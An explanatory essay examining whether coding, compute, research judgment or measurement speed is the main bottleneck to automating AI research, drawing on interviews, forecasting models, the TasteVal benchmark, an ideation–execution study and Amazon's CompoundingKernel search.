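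The argument that coding is still the tightest limit rests on how researchers spend their time. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*. According to Epoch AI's summary of these interviews, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, forming hypotheses and planning take little of a project's time compared with engineering work such as coding and debugging. The researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and all of them expected it to drive most of the automation of AI research over the next five years.

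Faster coding helps less and less as it takes up less of the total. If coding and debugging make up a fraction f of the work and become s times as fast, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose f is 70% (an invented figure). Doubling the speed of coding then makes the project 1.54 times as fast, and coding 20 times as fast makes it 2.99 times as fast. Even instant code would only raise this to 3.33.

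The main rival view is that compute is the tighter limit. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and every copy thought 30 times as fast. Even with 900 times as much thinking, they expected compute to be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often takes experiments that use a lot of compute and take time to run. But according to a cross-post of the piece, they also thought AI labor could probably get much more insight out of the same compute.

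Other researchers expect judgment to be the obstacle. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can easily produce many. One researcher at a leading company disagreed, saying that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

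These are opinions from small groups, and most predate the current coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more recent evidence from the company's own research staff. By mid-August 2026, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, though the company's compute had also grown. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

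But agents did very little of the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and says compute may matter more as other limits ease. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading companies delegate all their coding, yet GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

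More compute may not help an agent that plans poor experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Codex reran eight projects on H100 chips instead of less powerful A6000s. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's experiment design was the limit. This is weak evidence about compute in general, because the automated reviewer scored agents' papers higher than human reviewers did, and faster chips can help only if the planned experiments make use of them.

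### Forecasts that separate coding from judgment

Some forecasters treat coding and judgment as separate skills that AI may master at different times. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires research taste equal to the best human researcher's, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

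In this model, automated coding speeds up experiments, but further improvements in coding help less as the project runs short of compute. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more valuable. The time between the two milestones therefore depends on how scarce compute is, how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly that taste improves. The group acknowledges that many of the model's settings are guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that a project with abundant AI labor would switch to research that needs less compute.

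METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the forecast for being too sensitive to one uncertain setting. Changing that setting could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model doesn't use that setting, but it treats coding and taste as a single skill, so it can't show which one is the limit.

In a later update, AI Futures Project gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a speedup factor of about 2 in 2026 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. He expected the factor minus one to double every five months. Growing from 2 to 20 means going from 1 to 19 on that scale, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If these guesses are roughly right, coding still slows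 research considerably but won't for much longer.

### When people write the code

One way to separate ideas from coding is to have skilled people carry out ideas that a model proposed. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned 24 to ideas from a system based on Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 19 to ideas from human experts, on topics the participants had chosen. The participants spent an average of 103 hours writing the code, running the experiments and producing a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code. Neither the participants nor the reviewers knew where the ideas came from.

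Other experts had already scored the same ideas as written proposals, so the researchers could compare scores before and after the work. All scores are out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas: before → after | Model ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

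The model's ideas started with higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures and ended with lower ones, and their scores fell significantly more on each measure. The study therefore shows that the model's proposals looked much better than they turned out to be. The final difference between the two groups was not significant when each project counted once, so we can't conclude from the study that the human ideas were better.

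Bad code is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality, 3.58 out of 5. Scores for how faithfully the work followed the idea were also almost the same, at 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for the model's. Participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method.

Some of the model's plans were impractical. Six of its ideas called for people to judge the results, and the participants replaced the human judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the main finding. Reviewers of the finished work mostly found problems that were hard to see in a proposal, such as weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

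Predicting which ideas will work is hard for people too. The ideas' scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agree on which proposal is better. It still estimates that researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

This study is the best evidence that a model's ideas can disappoint even when coding isn't the problem. But Claude-3.5-Sonnet dates from 2024, and all the ideas were for new prompting methods, which need no new loss function, backward pass or kernel. Participants abandoned only one idea because it was too vague to carry out, and they would probably have abandoned more if the ideas had been for new training procedures.

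### When one model writes everyone's code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgment in newer models by giving them and a group of human experts the same programmer, a separate agent that runs Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. The model or person being tested acts as the researcher, describing experiments in words and interpreting the results. The agent writes and runs the code without being told whether the researcher is a person or a model, and the researcher never sees the code.

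The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and fine-tuning them. The details are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar task that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, aiming for a small model trained on that text to predict clean web pages well. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing, within 120 hours in total. The researcher sees validation scores during the attempt, but the result depends on a hidden test set.

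The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Each model made six attempts at each task.

The main measure is how much compute the researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 40 GPU-hours and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. This measure can show few improvements once a model has passed the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and converted the results. The second measure is the quality of the final result, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's solution.

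| Who chose the experiments | Compute efficiency (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

With the same programmer, Opus 5.5 was about 19 times as efficient as GPT-5. A system can therefore improve a lot by choosing better experiments, even if its programmer stays the same. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

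Its lead was much smaller in the final result than in efficiency. Efficiency has also improved faster over time. It has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, so current models reach a good solution much sooner than older ones, while the quality of the final result has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained an important component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most of the efficient attempts combined published methods. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% tuning an existing recipe, 72% combining known methods and 8% modifying a known method. TasteVal therefore shows that models can match experts at improving a known kind of solution within a week, but it provides little evidence about whether models or experts would invent better training procedures.

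With Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Model gives a 51% chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI capabilities come faster than the last. That chance rises to 88% if taste keeps improving at the rate measured with TasteVal. But the higher figure assumes that skill at choosing which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves at the same rate. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

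### What the fixed coder hides

Using the same coder for every researcher makes the comparison fair, but it limits them all to ideas that Opus 4.8 can build. If a description leaves out something important, or the coder can't follow it exactly, the coder must report the experiment as failed. This prevents implementation drift, but it also means that an excellent idea beyond the coder's ability gets no credit. Jaffe and Sherburn count the experiments that the monitors rejected and those that researchers canceled, but not those that the coder failed to build.

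The rules also discourage some kinds of ideas. A monitor rejects any description that specifies low-level optimizations, so a researcher can't explain how to fuse a new layer into one kernel. In the published sample task, the training program is fixed except for a few settings, so a new loss function isn't allowed. These restrictions and the 40-hour budget may partly explain the absence of invented methods.

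Failed code also carries little penalty in TasteVal, because only GPU time counts toward the compute budget. An hour spent fixing a program on the CPU counts toward the 120-hour limit, but few attempts came close to it. The same hour would cost more in a company where the fix holds up staff or leaves GPUs idle.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether splitting the work between two agents held models back. Opus 4.8 had an efficiency of 0.80 when it did everything itself and 0.84 when it directed a separate copy of itself. The split evidently did little harm. But the same model wrote the code both times, so the check doesn't show how much a better programmer would help.

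### Reliable measurements

A search can have good ideas, working code and plenty of GPUs, and still progress slowly because results take too long to arrive. This happened in CompoundingKernel, Amazon's kernel search. Early in the run, Qu and colleagues found that about five jobs were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each job reserved a GPU while the CPU compiled its kernel and during a start-up delay of 12 to 15 seconds.

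The team moved compilation out of the reserved time, cut the start-up delay to milliseconds and made some other changes. The system then evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs. Adding more agents would probably have only made the queue longer. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limited the search, although they haven't tested this by varying the number of agents. The changes were software improvements, so coding ability still mattered, but for the system that ran the experiments rather than for the kernels.

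A measured speedup can be misleading if the tests miss errors in the code. On one problem, a backward pass for an attention layer, the fastest early kernel ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed the official tests. An additional check found that its rounding errors became too large on some other input sizes. Fixing this reduced the speedup to 4.17 times, but the search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually reached 15.20 times.

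Timing a kernel takes seconds, while measuring a training idea can take hours, and the result varies from run to run. Suppose a new loss function improves the result by 0.5%, and repeated runs of the same program vary with a standard deviation s of 0.5%. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Each version needs eight runs, or 16 in total, for the improvement to be twice the standard error. An improvement half as large would need 64 runs in total. So even if the code works the first time, a lack of compute can prevent researchers from measuring improvements reliably.

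Models still handle uncertain results less well than experts do. In the TasteVal attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The team also hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

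### How the limits interact

Better coding can shift the limit to something else, such as compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system can code 20 ideas a week and has enough GPUs for 50 training runs a week. If each idea needs one run, coding is the limit and 30 runs go unused. If the system coded three times as fast, it could implement 60 ideas a week but would have enough compute to test only 50.

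The new coder can also build more complicated ideas, which usually need more testing. A new optimizer may need runs at several step sizes before anyone can judge it, and a new attention layer needs its gradients checked. If each idea now takes four runs, the GPUs can handle only 12 ideas a week, fewer than the old coder could build. The system may still make more progress if those 12 are better, but its choice of ideas then matters much more. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* similarly identifies the main challenge as implementing research ideas correctly, running meaningful experiments and interpreting them reliably, rather than producing plausible code.

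Easing one limit can also ease another. A faster kernel saves GPU time, so the same chips can run more experiments. More thinking can also save compute. With the same coder, Opus 5's efficiency in TasteVal rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. This supports the view of the researchers Forethought interviewed that AI labor could get more out of limited compute, at least on small tasks.

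Coding is probably no longer the tightest limit for ideas that need only ordinary PyTorch on one GPU. Agents from 2026 can debug such programs, and in TasteVal the choice of experiments made a very large difference with the same coder. Coding may well still be the tightest limit when an idea needs a new backward kernel or a new way to divide training among many chips. Benchmark results are much weaker for that kind of work, and neither TasteVal nor the study with human programmers tested such ideas.

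### What would show that coding is the limit

Showing that coding is the tightest limit would take an experiment that improves one part of the system at a time and compares the gains. Failed programs alone aren't enough evidence. For example, GPT-5 couldn't complete the programs for some of Sonnet's GRPO ideas, but those ideas might not have beaten the best one anyway.

TasteVal already has most of what is needed to test whether coding is the tightest limit. Opus 5.5 could first choose experiments for the current coder with 40 GPU-hours. Three more sets of attempts could each change one part of that setup, by using a stronger coder, 80 GPU-hours, or a better researcher than Opus 5.5. Coding would be the tightest limit if the stronger coder improved the final result most, after someone had checked that the programs matched their descriptions. The tasks would have to allow new loss functions,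 layers and kernels, because a task with a fixed training program can't measure the benefit of a better coder.

A laboratory could also look at where work piles up. Coding is the limit if GPUs sit idle while promising ideas wait for someone to write or fix the code, and compute is the limit if finished programs wait for busy GPUs. In CompoundingKernel, finished kernels waited while the GPUs sat mostly idle, which suggested that the measurement system was the limit. If neither ideas nor programs have to wait and the results still don't improve, the laboratory probably needs better ideas.
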